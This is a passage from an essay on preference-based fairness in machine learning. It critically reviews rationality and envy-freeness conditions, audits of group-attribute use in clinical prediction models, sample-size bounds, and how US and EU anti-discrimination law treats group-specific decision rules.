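Each left-hand side is the error of the other classifier minus the error of the group's own, so a positive gap means the group does better with its own classifier. The 2019 paper reverses the subtraction but still requires the result to be at least zero. Taken literally, this would make each group's own classifier the worst one for that group.

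Ustun and colleagues explain the conditions in terms of what patients would choose to disclose. Rationality means that a group has no reason to withhold its sex or age and get the pooled classifier instead, and envy-freeness means that it has no reason to report being another group. They add that a majority of each group would choose its own classifier, but this is true only among people whose predictions differ between the two classifiers. If a group's own classifier corrects six mistakes per hundred members and introduces four new ones, six people have a reason to prefer it, four have a reason to prefer the alternative, and the other 90 have no reason to prefer either.

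An error rate also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. A classifier with fewer errors overall can miss more cancers, so patients might reasonably prefer the one with more errors.

### Two groups that need opposite rules

Ustun and colleagues illustrate the conditions with two groups and two yes-or-no features. The table gives the number of people with positive and negative labels.

| Features present | Group A, positive and negative | Group B, positive and negative |
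|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 and 101 | 100 and 50 |
| Only the first | 101 and 50 | 50 and 100 |
| Only the second | 101 and 50 | 50 and 100 |
| Both | 101 and 50 | 50 and 100 |

The best rule for group A predicts a positive label for anyone with at least one feature. It is wrong about 50 of the 151 people in each row, or 33%. The best rule for group B does the reverse and is also wrong 33% of the time.

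Pooling the data gives 150 positive and 151 negative labels in the first row, and 151 positive and 150 negative in each of the others. Each row's majority label leads by only one person, but this makes group A's rule the most accurate pooled classifier, and that rule misclassifies 67% of group B.

In every row, the more accurate prediction for one group is the less accurate one for the other. A pooled classifier that must be equally accurate for both groups therefore has to use group A's better prediction in two rows and group B's in the other two. Predicting a positive label only for people with both features does this, and it is wrong about exactly half of each group. Compared with the unconstrained pooled classifier, accuracy is 17 percentage points lower for group A and 17 points higher for group B. Separate classifiers would have had an error rate of 33% for both groups.

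The loss comes from making the groups share one classifier. The separate classifiers have almost identical error rates, so they would satisfy an equal-accuracy constraint with a tiny tolerance.

### Why exact minimisation removes one kind of envy

Suppose a hospital uses integer programming to give each group the rule with the fewest training errors in that group. Write $\hat R_z$ for the error rate on training data and $\Theta$ for the set of rules the hospital can choose from. The pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers also come from $\Theta$, so both conditions hold on the training data:

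$$\hat R_z(\theta_z)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\hat R_z(\theta)\le\hat R_z(\theta_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R_z(\theta_z)\le\hat R_z(\theta_{z'}).$$

The same step does not prevent envy over favourable decisions. If a positive prediction in the example above means a loan, group A's rule would approve 75% of group B, while group B's own rule approves 25%. Group B would get three times as many loans under group A's rule, so it envies group A in the 2017 sense, even though its own rule makes half as many mistakes about its members. To rule out this envy by the same argument, the bank would have to give each group the rule that approves the most people, which means approving everyone.

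### How much data the guarantee needs

A rule with the fewest errors on training data may not have the fewest on new patients. Let $\hat\epsilon_z$ be the smallest of group $z$'s gaps on the training data, over the pooled classifier and every other group's. With $k$ groups, Ustun and colleagues prove that both conditions hold for true error rates with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every $\hat\epsilon_z$ is positive and

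$$n_z\;\ge\;\frac{64\ln|\Theta|+4\ln(2k^2/\delta)}{\hat\epsilon_z^{\,2}}\quad\text{for every group},$$

where $n_z$ is the group's number of examples and $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible rules.

Two yes-or-no features allow 14 different linear rules. For two groups and 95% confidence, the numerator is $64\ln 14+4\ln 160\approx 189$. If the smallest gap is one third, as it is for group B above, each group needs 1,703 examples. If it is five percentage points, each group needs about 75,700. Adding features quickly increases the number of rules, and therefore the number of examples needed.

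These figures are pessimistic. A standard argument from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives the same guarantee with

$$n_z\ge\frac{2\ln(2k|\Theta|/\delta)}{\hat\epsilon_z^{\,2}}.$$

That reduces 1,703 to 127 and 75,700 to about 5,600. Group B, with 600 people, meets the second requirement but not the first. Neither formula applies to group A. Its own rule is identical to the pooled classifier, so its gap is zero and it cannot lose anything by having that rule.

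### Splitting groups one attribute at a time

Sex, age and ethnicity together can define dozens of groups, many of them too small to train a classifier on. Ustun and colleagues therefore use a procedure that grows a tree of groups and then prunes it:

1. Start with the pooled classifier for everybody.
2. For each group in the current tree, try splitting it by every attribute not yet used there. Skip splits that leave too little data, for instance fewer examples than features.
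3. Train a classifier for each new group by minimising its errors exactly, with integer programming.
4. Keep the split that gives the lowest violation score, record the tree, and return to step 2 until no split is possible.
5. Test every recorded tree on held-out data. Discard any tree in which some group significantly prefers another classifier, and choose among the rest by a stated cost, such as the error rate of the worst-off group.

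The violation score is meant to bound the probability that a tree breaks either condition. Each comparison adds $4e^{-n_z\hat\Delta^2/2}$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the gap on the training data. A group of 600 adds 0.20 if its gap is ten points and 1.89 if its gap is five. A value above 1 is useless as a probability, but it can still be used to rank trees. The formula is flawed because it squares the gap, so a group that clearly loses adds as little as one that clearly gains. Losses can occur even on training data, since the procedure checks preferences for the finest groups, and several of them may share a classifier.

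The pruning step should catch such cases. It uses McNemar's test, which counts only the people whom exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. If a group has 30 such people, the other classifier has to be right about at least 20 of them for the difference to be significant at the 10% level.

However, a tree with 12 groups and nine classifiers needs 108 such tests. Ustun and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the threshold falls to 0.09%. The other classifier would then have to win by 24 to 6. The correction prevents the procedure from discarding good trees by chance, but it makes real harm to a small group easy to miss.

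The procedure left no significant violations on the test data of any of their five datasets. The other results vary more:

| Dataset | Finest groups | Classifiers in the chosen tree | Largest gain in accuracy for any group | Change in the accuracy gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12 | 9 | 10.0 points | +1.9 points |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 2 | 30.8 points | −6.8 points |
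| COMPAS, any arrest | 6 | 2 | 2.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 4 | 2.8 points | +0.8 points |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 6 | 6 | 14.4 points | −8.4 points |

The gains are relative to the pooled classifier. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on two datasets and narrowed on three. This is unsurprising because neither condition compares one group's accuracy with another's.

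When Ustun and colleagues grew the tree with logistic regression instead of exact minimisation, violations appeared on four of the five datasets, so splitting alone doesn't explain the good result. On COMPAS arrests, giving each of the six groups its own logistic regression raised one group's accuracy by 11.5 points but left three violations.

### When disclosing a group makes predictions worse

Most clinical models take sex, age or race as extra features rather than using a separate classifier for each group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show that people can get worse predictions from such a model than they would get by withholding that information.

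They call their standard "fair use", after the copyright rule on using material without the owner's permission. Its two conditions are again rationality and accuracy-based envy-freeness. Here $\theta_z$ is the single model with $z$ entered as the person's group, and $\theta_0$ is a generic model trained without group attributes. A developer can check rationality by training one extra model, $\theta_0$, and envy-freeness by changing the group in each record and rerunning the single model.

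In their example, a logistic regression screens patients for sleep apnoea. These are error rates on the training data:

| Group | Patients | Generic model | With sex and age | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
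| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

Overall error falls by one point, yet it rises for young men and older women. These increases amount to roughly one more error among the young men and three more among the older women. The table alone is therefore weak evidence, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effects on test data.

One cause is one-hot encoding, the usual way of adding the attributes. It gives the model one adjustment for sex and one for each age band, and the model adds them together. In an invented example, all 25 young men and all 25 old women have the condition, and none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. The generic model predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 mistakes. The best linear model with one adjustment for sex and one for age predicts the condition for everyone except old men. It makes only 24 mistakes,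 but all of them are on young women, for whom the generic model was always right. Giving each combination of sex and age its own adjustment would fix this case.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then looked for violations on six clinical datasets. With logistic regression and one-hot encoding, which they describe as the standard set-up, they report a significant violation in error rate for at least one group on four of the six datasets, although their table lists violations on five. The table also shows, less expectedly, that the standard set-up seldom helped even on average. Gains here are reductions in test error, in percentage points.

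| Prediction | Overall gain, one-hot encoding | Overall gain, separate classifiers | Worst group's gain, separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | −1.0 | 7.0 | −7.8 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock (eICU records) | −0.4 | −0.9 | −8.6 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock (MIMIC records) | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | −1.3 | 2.6 | −8.4 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC records) | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
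| Death in intensive care (SAPS II study) | 0.0 | 0.4 | −23.3 |

One-hot encoding lowered overall error on only one dataset. Separate classifiers lowered it on five, but on four datasets they raised at least one group's error by more than seven points. The heart-disease figures are mostly noise because the test set had only about 36 patients across four groups.

### Repairing a model

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried several remedies, including an adjustment for every combination of attributes, separate classifiers, and equal sample sizes. Separate classifiers removed every violation in the MIMIC data on cardiogenic shock. In the eICU data, an adjustment for every combination helped old men but created a new violation for old women. No remedy worked in every case, and they conclude that checking for violations is the most reliable way to avoid them.

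Suriyakumar and colleagues also audited a model that predicts death among patients with acute kidney injury, using six groups defined by sex and race. Adding sex and race to the model lowered overall test error by 1.4 points but raised error by 2.7 points for black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. They argue that a clinical model should include race only when there is evidence that it helps.

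Their simplest repair is to give a harmed group the generic model's predictions. This resolves only violations of rationality, although they write that it resolves all violations. In their figures, men in the "other" category would have gained 5.6 points by reporting a different race. Switching them to the generic model gains them 1.9 points, so they would still do 3.7 points better with another group's predictions.

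A second repair gives each group whichever of three models works best for it: the generic model, the model that uses sex and race, or a classifier trained on that group alone. The model that uses sex and race was wrong 55.5% of the time for black women, and this repair cut their error rate by more than 30 percentage points. If the researchers chose each group's model using the same patients they scored it on, the gain on new patients would be smaller.

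Checking is not always possible either. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, consider any test meant to tell two situations apart: either some group gains nothing from disclosing its attributes, or every group gains at least $\epsilon$. They average the test's chance of error in the two situations, so tossing a coin scores 50%. With $a$ yes-or-no attributes, and so $2^a$ groups of equal size, keeping the worst-case score down to $v$ takes at least

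$$\frac{\ln\left(1+4\cdot 2^a(1-2v)^2\right)}{\ln(1+\epsilon^2)}$$

people in each group. For one attribute, a gain of five points and a score of 25%, that is 440 people per group. For a gain of one point, it is nearly 11,000. With only 100 people in total, the score for a one-point gain is above 40% whatever test the hospital uses.

Cornelis and colleagues also illustrate this with a real model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will stay more than three days. On 13,337 test patients, adding age and race lowered overall error by 0.26 points, but raised it by 0.26 points for older non-white patients and by 2.2 points for younger ones. No test could reliably establish whether every group gained at least 0.2 points, their chosen threshold. They expect a hospital in this position to keep the generic model, which seems right to me because the burden of proof should fall on the model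 that requires more personal information.

### Groups learned from the data

All these methods need to know who belongs to which group. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang drop that requirement and let an algorithm find the groups. A group classifier looks at a person's features and assigns them to one of $K$ learned groups, each with its own classifier $\theta_j$. Training tries to maximise the gaps in both conditions:

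$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left\{\left[\hat R_j(\theta_0)-\hat R_j(\theta_j)\right]+\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}\left[\hat R_j(\theta_l)-\hat R_j(\theta_j)\right]\right\}.$$

The first bracket measures rationality and the second envy-freeness, both on training data. Each error rate has the size of a learned group in its denominator, which makes training unstable when a group is small. Cai and colleagues therefore replace each group's size with the size of the whole dataset. With two groups, leaving out constants, the objective becomes

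$$\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{error of the other classifier on person } i\;-\;3\times\text{error of the assigned classifier on person } i\right),$$

where each error is 1 or 0. This has two awkward consequences. Large groups now count for more than small ones. And the algorithm earns credit when a classifier is wrong about people outside its group, at a third of the rate it loses for being wrong about its own members. It can therefore reduce envy by making the alternatives worse, which helps nobody. The bank that added a condition to the men's rule so that no woman would pass it used the same trick.

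The algorithm replaces the 0-or-1 errors and group assignments with smooth functions. It then takes small gradient steps, first for the group classifier, which is a neural network with 100 hidden units, and then for the logistic regressions that make the predictions. Cai and colleagues added a penalty for unequal group sizes because the algorithm tended to put most people in one group without it. The printed formula for the smooth error is missing an absolute value, and the printed objective adds the penalty when it should subtract it, because the algorithm maximises the objective.

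If the features reveal the sensitive attribute and the group classifier can reproduce it, the best learned groups provably score at least as well on the original objective as groups defined by that attribute. This guarantee applies to the best possible solution, which gradient steps may not find.

The experiments measure the share of people whose assigned classifier is right whenever any other classifier is right, referred to here as the no-regret share. This measure is generous because it includes people whom every classifier gets wrong, and a set of identical classifiers would score 100%. The table compares two learned groups with two groups defined by one sensitive attribute.

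| Dataset | Accuracy, learned groups | Accuracy, split by attribute | Accuracy, pooled | No-regret share, learned groups | No-regret share, split by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83.4% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 81.9% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 78.9% |
| Bank marketing | 90.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% | 97.7% | 93.4% |

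Learned groups gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets. Splitting by attribute gave a slightly higher no-regret share on Adult, but the difference is about the size of the run-to-run variation. The 0.6-point lead on violent crime means just as little, since the same method scores 96.3% on that dataset in another of the paper's tables.

On all four datasets, training a separate classifier for each social group was less accurate than training one pooled classifier. At least one of the two groups must therefore have had lower test accuracy than under the pooled classifier, so this simplest use of separate classifiers failed rationality by at least a small margin.

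Cai and colleagues also compared their method with clustering, which groups people by the similarity of their features. They made 15 comparisons, using two, three and four groups on each of five datasets. Clustering always had the lower no-regret share but was more accurate in four comparisons. With four groups on the Adult dataset, clustering was 82.6% accurate, while the learned groups were 81.0% accurate, slightly below the pooled classifier. Going from two learned groups to four raised the no-regret share from 90.7% to 94.0% but lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. An objective that rewards mistakes about people outside a group could well produce that pattern.

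In a last comparison, learned groups had no reported violations on Adult and the two COMPAS tasks, while methods from the 2019 paper had up to three. The test is not like-for-like, because two learned groups allow only four comparisons, whereas the 2019 figures for Adult cover up to 144 comparisons among 12 social groups. The test also leaves out the version with exact minimisation, which had no violations either.

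The gain in accuracy may have little to do with preferences. The group classifier uses only a person's ordinary features, so the system is a single rule that does not take group membership as an input and therefore satisfies treatment parity. Unlike a single logistic regression, this rule can have a nonlinear decision boundary, which may explain the gain. A pooled neural network might be as accurate, but Cai and colleagues did not test one.

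### Whether social groups stay protected

A guarantee for learned groups doesn't carry over to men and women, or to black and white patients. For example, the algorithm might split 100 men and 100 women into two learned groups, each with 50 men and 50 women.

| | Errors of the pooled classifier | Errors of the learned group's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, 50 men | 15 | 5 |
| Group 1, 50 women | 10 | 15 |
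| Group 2, 50 men | 15 | 5 |
| Group 2, 50 women | 10 | 15 |

Errors fall from 25 to 20 in each learned group, so rationality holds. Envy-freeness also holds if each classifier would make 30 errors on the other learned group. But women's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, while men's falls from 30% to 10%.

Rationality carries over from learned groups to social groups if no learned group mixes people from different social groups. Each social group is then made up of whole learned groups, so if none of those does worse, neither does the social group. However, the objective does not encourage this separation. On the COMPAS arrest data, Cai and colleagues found that one learned group had a much larger share of non-white men under 45 and the other had a much larger share of non-white women aged 25 to 45, but both contained people of every kind.

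Ustun and colleagues had a similar problem with groups that were too broad, so they checked the conditions for the finest social groups they could define. A hospital could do the same with learned groups, but it would need the demographic data that the method is designed to do without. It could collect that data only for the audit. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend recording race for audits even when a model doesn't use it, and telling patients why.

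## The case for preference over equality, and the objections

Zafar and colleagues turned to preferences because they thought parity too strict. It can rule out more accurate decisions that every group would also like better. They do not set the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. A group's interest is the share of its members who get the favourable decision.
2. The group's average speaks for its members.
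3. A decision maker may use group membership as long as no group envies another.
4. Inequality is not unfair if it leaves no group worse off.

If all four conditions hold, a bank may lend to 60% of one group and 30% of another, under different rules, as long as neither group would do better under the alternative.

### Loans that hurt the borrower

A borrower who defaults may lose their savings, their collateral and their access to credit. Let $g$ be what a repaid loan is worth to the borrower and $l$ what a default costs them. For someone who repays with probability $p$, the loan is worth on average

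$$p\,g-(1-p)\,l\;=\;(g+l)\left(p-\frac{l}{g+l}\right).$$

If a default harms a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helps, the loan benefits only people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

The bank that raised group A's approvals from 20 to 35 to match a parity baseline lent to 15 extra borrowers, each with less than an even chance of repaying. Suppose that 40% of them repay, compared with 80% of the first 20, and that a repaid loan counts as +1 and a default as −2.

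| | First 20 borrowers | 15 extra borrowers | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Default | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Value to borrowers | +8 | −12 | −4 |

Neither of the 2017 measures reflects the harm to group A, whose members would have been better off without the extra loans. The group's benefit rises from 20% to 35%. Its conditional benefit also rises, because that measure includes the six extra people who repay but not the nine who default.

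A defender of preference-based fairness can answer that this is a fault in the measure of benefit. The bank could keep both definitions but replace each approval with the loan's estimated value to the borrower. It would then have to estimate how much a default harms the borrower, and how likely people it has never lent to are to repay. Counting approvals is a reasonable shortcut when the lender is more cautious than the borrower needs to be. A lender that approves only people with at least a 90% chance of repaying makes almost no loans that are bad bets for the borrower. The shortcut fails when a fairness condition leads the lender to approve people whose chance of repaying is too low for the loan to benefit them on average, which preferred impact can do.

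Approved loans also differ in size. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, score how satisfied each person is with a decision, using any relevant features, and require the groups' average scores to be close. In their simulation, two groups have the same incomes and the same chance of a loan, but one group asks for $50,000 more. Adjusting the decisions to satisfy equalised odds left an average funding gap of $25,384. Their method closed the gap and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

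The gap was not obviously unfair. If people in one group ask for less because they need less, equal funding gives them nothing they wanted. A preference-based test could instead use the same scores to compare a group's average satisfaction under its own rule with its average under the other group's rule. Pichler and colleagues also point out that the right score depends on what the classifier is for. A high income estimate helps someone who is applying for credit but hurts them if it is used to calculate their tax.

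So the first premise is a rough approximation that a bank can improve when it is applied to loans, but it is the wrong measure for a diagnosis, because patients want the right answer rather than a particular one.

### When the group gains and its members lose

Group benefit depends only on how many of a group's members are approved, so a group can prefer a rule that would deny loans to many members who would otherwise get them. Zafar and colleagues concede in a footnote that individuals may disagree with their group and leave individual preferences to later work.

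Balcan and colleagues apply the test to individuals. Each person $x$ has a utility $u(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for each outcome $y$, and a classifier $h$ may pick outcomes by lottery. It is envy-free on a set of people $S$ if

$$u(x,h(x))\;\ge\;u(x,h(x'))\quad\text{for all } x,x'\in S,$$

where the utility of a lottery is its average utility. People here compare outcomes, not rules.

For loans, the individual test is too strict. If everyone values a loan at 1 and a refusal at 0, a person's utility is their probability $p(x)$ of getting a loan. Envy-freeness then requires $p(x)\ge p(x')$ and $p(x')\ge p(x)$ for every pair of people, so everyone must have the same chance. The bank would have to ignore everything it knows about who will repay. Balcan and colleagues accept that this is unreasonable when one outcome is good and the other is bad. They intend their test for cases such as advertising,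 where there are many outcomes and people's tastes differ.

Lotteries make the test easier to satisfy in those cases. Suppose a company earns most by showing advertisement $a$ to Ann and $b$ to Ben, but Ann values $a$ at 0.4 and $b$ at 0.6, so she envies Ben. A less profitable pairing shows $c$ to Ann, who values it at 1, and $d$ to Ben, which she values at 0. If the company uses the second pairing one time in six, Ann's own lottery is worth

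$$\tfrac56\times0.4+\tfrac16\times1=0.5$$

to her, and Ben's is worth $\tfrac56\times0.6=0.5$. She no longer envies him, and the company keeps its favourite pairing five times out of six.

The company can check for envy only among people it has data on, so Balcan and colleagues ask when the result carries over to everyone else. It may not carry over if there is no limit on the kind of classifier. For people described by $q$ features, they construct a case in which even a sample of $4^q/2$ people is too small. With ten features, that is 524,288 people. Whatever method the company uses to extend its decisions to people outside the sample, some preferences will almost certainly leave substantial envy in at least one in 25 pairs of people.

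Their main theorem is more encouraging. It covers classifiers that choose at random among $m$ fixed rules, all from a family with limited flexibility. They measure flexibility by the Natarajan dimension $d$, which is the size of the largest set of people on which the family can switch freely between two outcomes for each person. If the company checks a random sample of pairs and finds no envy, then with high probability at most a share $7\gamma$ of all pairs have envy greater than $4\gamma$. The number of pairs it needs grows roughly as

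$$\frac{d\,m^2}{\gamma^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With $d=10$, $m=3$ and $\gamma=0.01$, that is 900,000 pairs before those factors and an unspecified constant, for a guarantee that at most 7% of pairs have envy above 0.04. This is small only next to exponential growth. The theorem also takes people's utilities as known. Balcan and colleagues suggest estimating them, for instance from how often people click on an advertisement.

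### Envy between people who are alike

A person with poor qualifications may envy one with excellent qualifications without having grounds for complaint. Kim, Korolova and colleagues illustrate this in *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) with a university that assigns interviews at a careers fair. Three equally qualified students each want a different employer, and a fourth, with much lower grades, wants the same employer as the first. The university gives the first three the interviews they want and the fourth none, which seems fair even though the fourth student is envious.

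An older standard, individual fairness, requires similar people to get similar lotteries over outcomes. It handles the fourth student well but forbids giving the other three their favourites, because three similar students would then get three different results. Kim and colleagues combine the two standards. Let $\pi(i)$ be the lottery that person $i$ gets, $d(i,j)$ the difference between two people's relevant qualifications, and $D$ the difference between two lotteries, all on a scale from 0 to 1. For every pair of people there must be some alternative lottery $r$ such that

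$$D(r,\pi(j))\le d(i,j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad i \text{ likes } \pi(i) \text{ at least as much as } r.$$

A person $i$ may be treated very differently from a similar person $j$, but only if $i$ likes their own treatment at least as much as some treatment close to $j$'s.

On loans, the definition reduces to something simpler. If everyone wants a loan, the alternative that is easiest to beat gives $i$ a chance of $p(j)-d(i,j)$, or zero if that is negative. The condition is therefore $p(i)\ge p(j)-d(i,j)$. Applying it in both directions gives

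$$|p(i)-p(j)|\le d(i,j),$$

which is individual fairness again. Preferences drop out, and everything depends on who decides how different two applicants are. If they differ by 0.1 and the bank is certain to approve one, it must give the other at least a 90% chance. An ordinary cut-off fails unless any two people on opposite sides of it count as completely different.

Where tastes do differ, the combined standard can make people much better off. Suppose a platform has ten kinds of advertisement, everyone counts as similar, and each kind is the only one that a tenth of the users value. Individual fairness forces the same lottery on everyone, which gives at most a tenth of the satisfaction of showing each person their favourite, as the combined standard allows. Kim and colleagues also prove that the standard's conditions are linear for common kinds of preference, which makes the computation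 easier in this respect than training for preferred treatment. However, the conditions require a separate alternative lottery for each ordered pair of people, so 10,000 people need about 100 million lotteries.

Kim and colleagues also show that freedom from envy does not guarantee welfare. Suppose every user wants advertisement $p$ and nobody values $q$ or $r$. The company earns slightly more from showing $q$ to half its users and $r$ to the other half than from showing everyone $p$. If individual fairness requires the same treatment for all, the company chooses $p$. Under the combined standard, it can switch to $q$ and $r$, because users who value neither advertisement do not envy each other.

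#### Parity that takes account of preferences

Kim and colleagues sketch a similar change to demographic parity, which they call statistical parity. Their version protects one group, and it holds if there is an alternative set of decisions that

- leaves everyone outside the group with the same decisions as now,
- gives the group the same rate of positive decisions as everyone else, and
- is no better for any member of the group than the actual decisions.

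Suppose an employer offers a night-shift job to 60 of 100 men. Of 100 women, 50 want the job, and the employer offers it to exactly those 50. The rates are unequal, but offering the job to 60 women would mean including ten who don't want it. That would make no woman better off, so the decisions pass the preference-based test.

The definition is too lenient. Suppose the employer offers the job to only 10 of the 50 women who want it. The alternative could offer it to 60 women, made up of the same 10 and all 50 who don't want it. None of the women prefers that alternative, so the employer's decisions still pass, even though 40 women who wanted the job did not get it. The test lets the employer count every woman who doesn't want the job as if she had been offered it. Comparing offer rates among people who want the job would avoid this.

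The loophole closes if every woman wants the job, because the alternative can then include only women who already have offers. The condition then holds exactly when women's offer rate is at least as high as men's, which is one-sided parity. Preferences again make little difference when everyone wants the same thing.

The second premise is therefore false for individuals, but neither individual test is a good replacement in lending, because each has a problem that a group average avoids. One forbids the bank from distinguishing between applicants at all, and the other needs an agreed measure of how similar they are.

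### Group membership and the law

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the law often prohibits group-specific rules, but they claim that preferred treatment avoids the charge of "reverse discrimination" because no group would be better off under another group's classifier.

In the earlier example, a bank lends to women with feature 1 and to men with feature 2, and neither sex envies the other. Suppose nobody has both features. Then the bank refuses 40 women and 20 men whom it would have approved under the other sex's rule. Each of these 60 people can complain of sex discrimination, because somebody of the other sex with the same features got a loan. The lack of envy between the groups does not resolve that complaint.

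US employment law protects the individual. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women about 15% more than men for the same monthly pension because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held this unlawful, since many individual women would not outlive the average man. A 1991 amendment also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests for different racial groups or sexes. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of a majority group need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a claim. An employer could therefore face a claim from an individual man or woman even if its rules satisfied preferred treatment.

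The claim about reverse discrimination is more plausible as a moral argument about groups. If the bank approves more people of each sex under that sex's own rule than it would under the other's, it is hard to argue that it has given either sex the easier rule overall. But this doesn't answer the complaint an individual would take to court.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion, national origin and marital status. Age is an exception, because the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long allowed lenders to use separate scorecards for different age groups. If a scorecard covers a narrow range of ages that includes the elderly, the lender must ensure that the system does not count their age against them as a class. This is quite close to preferred treatment for one group and shows that a legislature could permit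 group-specific rules on such terms, though US law does not do so for race or sex.

#### Changes in 2026

The rule that ended the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's use of disparate impact took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). These changes reduce federal pressure on lenders to equalise results, but they do not legalise group-specific rules, because the ban on disparate treatment remains.

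Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus on disparate treatment and discrimination by proxy. A pooled rule that relies on a proxy for sex satisfies preferred treatment but could be unlawful as discrimination by proxy. The article also warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, since they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself, so an agency cannot repeal it by changing a regulation.

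The new rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer credit on special terms to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it. These programmes were the closest US credit law came to the looser rule that preferred impact may require for a disadvantaged group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that for-profit lenders can now hardly offer them. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance in August that had encouraged such programmes.

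The courts may still overturn the rule. NCLC reports a challenge in the District of Columbia, and Rouzer describes a suit filed in Massachusetts on 29 October that contests both the restrictions on these programmes and the change on disparate impact. Even if both suits succeed, a lender could not choose each applicant's decision rule by race or sex just because no group preferred another group's rule.

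#### Insurance in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive requires equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services, and forbids insurers from charging individuals different premiums because of their sex. It originally let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, because an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment.

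Some of the pricing that the ruling ended would have failed preferred treatment too. If young men pay more than young women with identical driving records, men would do better under the women's tariff. But the ruling also catches tariffs that pass. Suppose an insurer gives its low premium to women who drive little and to men who have small cars:

| | Low premium under the women's tariff | Low premium under the men's tariff |
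|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 60 | 45 |
| 100 men | 50 | 70 |

Neither sex, as a group, would gain from switching to the other's pricing. But a woman with a small car and a long commute still pays more than a man with the same car and commute, only because of her sex. The directive forbids differences in individuals' premiums, so the group totals are no defence.

The Court's reasoning was fairly narrow: it relied on the directive's assumption that men and women are in comparable situations, and did not examine whether the statistics were sound. After the ruling, European Commission guidelines let insurers keep using factors correlated with sex, such as engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right. EU law also restricts neutral-looking practices that put one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are objectively justified. So a European lender has to defend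 unequal results as well as unequal rules, and a lack of envy between groups is not enough to justify either.

The third premise may be ethically defensible, but it does not match US or European law on race and sex in lending or hiring.

### Equality that helps nobody

The strongest support for the fourth premise comes from cases in which equality makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell discuss one in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, where a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it catches 60 of every 100 cases among Black patients and 90 of every 100 among white patients. The hospital changes its least certain predictions for Black patients and now catches 75 of their cases, but going further would produce too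 many false alarms. It could still equalize the rates by catching only 75 among white patients, but that would miss 15 more cancers without helping any Black patient.

Fairness methods often make the better-off group worse off because they look for equality with the smallest loss of accuracy. Changing the predictions the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of those. Raising one group's rate while lowering the other's closes the gap sooner than raising one alone. When Mittelstadt and his co-authors ran the introductory example of the Fairlearn toolkit on the Adult income data, enforcing any of three parity measures raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's. Researchers usually report only the remaining gap, so readers cannot see which group was made worse off.

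An alternative is to set a minimum rate of positive predictions for every group. One test on the Adult dataset raised women's rate to the level it would have under demographic parity and left men's rate alone. This is in effect preferred impact with a demographic parity baseline, and it was more accurate than demographic parity. Raising women's rate all the way to men's reduced accuracy more. The plots of these trade-offs use training data, so results for new people would be noisier.

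Philosophers call the general argument the levelling-down objection. It applies to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters. In one example, a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. Letting all three drown would treat them equally, but hardly anyone thinks that would be better. Most egalitarians avoid the objection because they care about people's welfare as well as equality.

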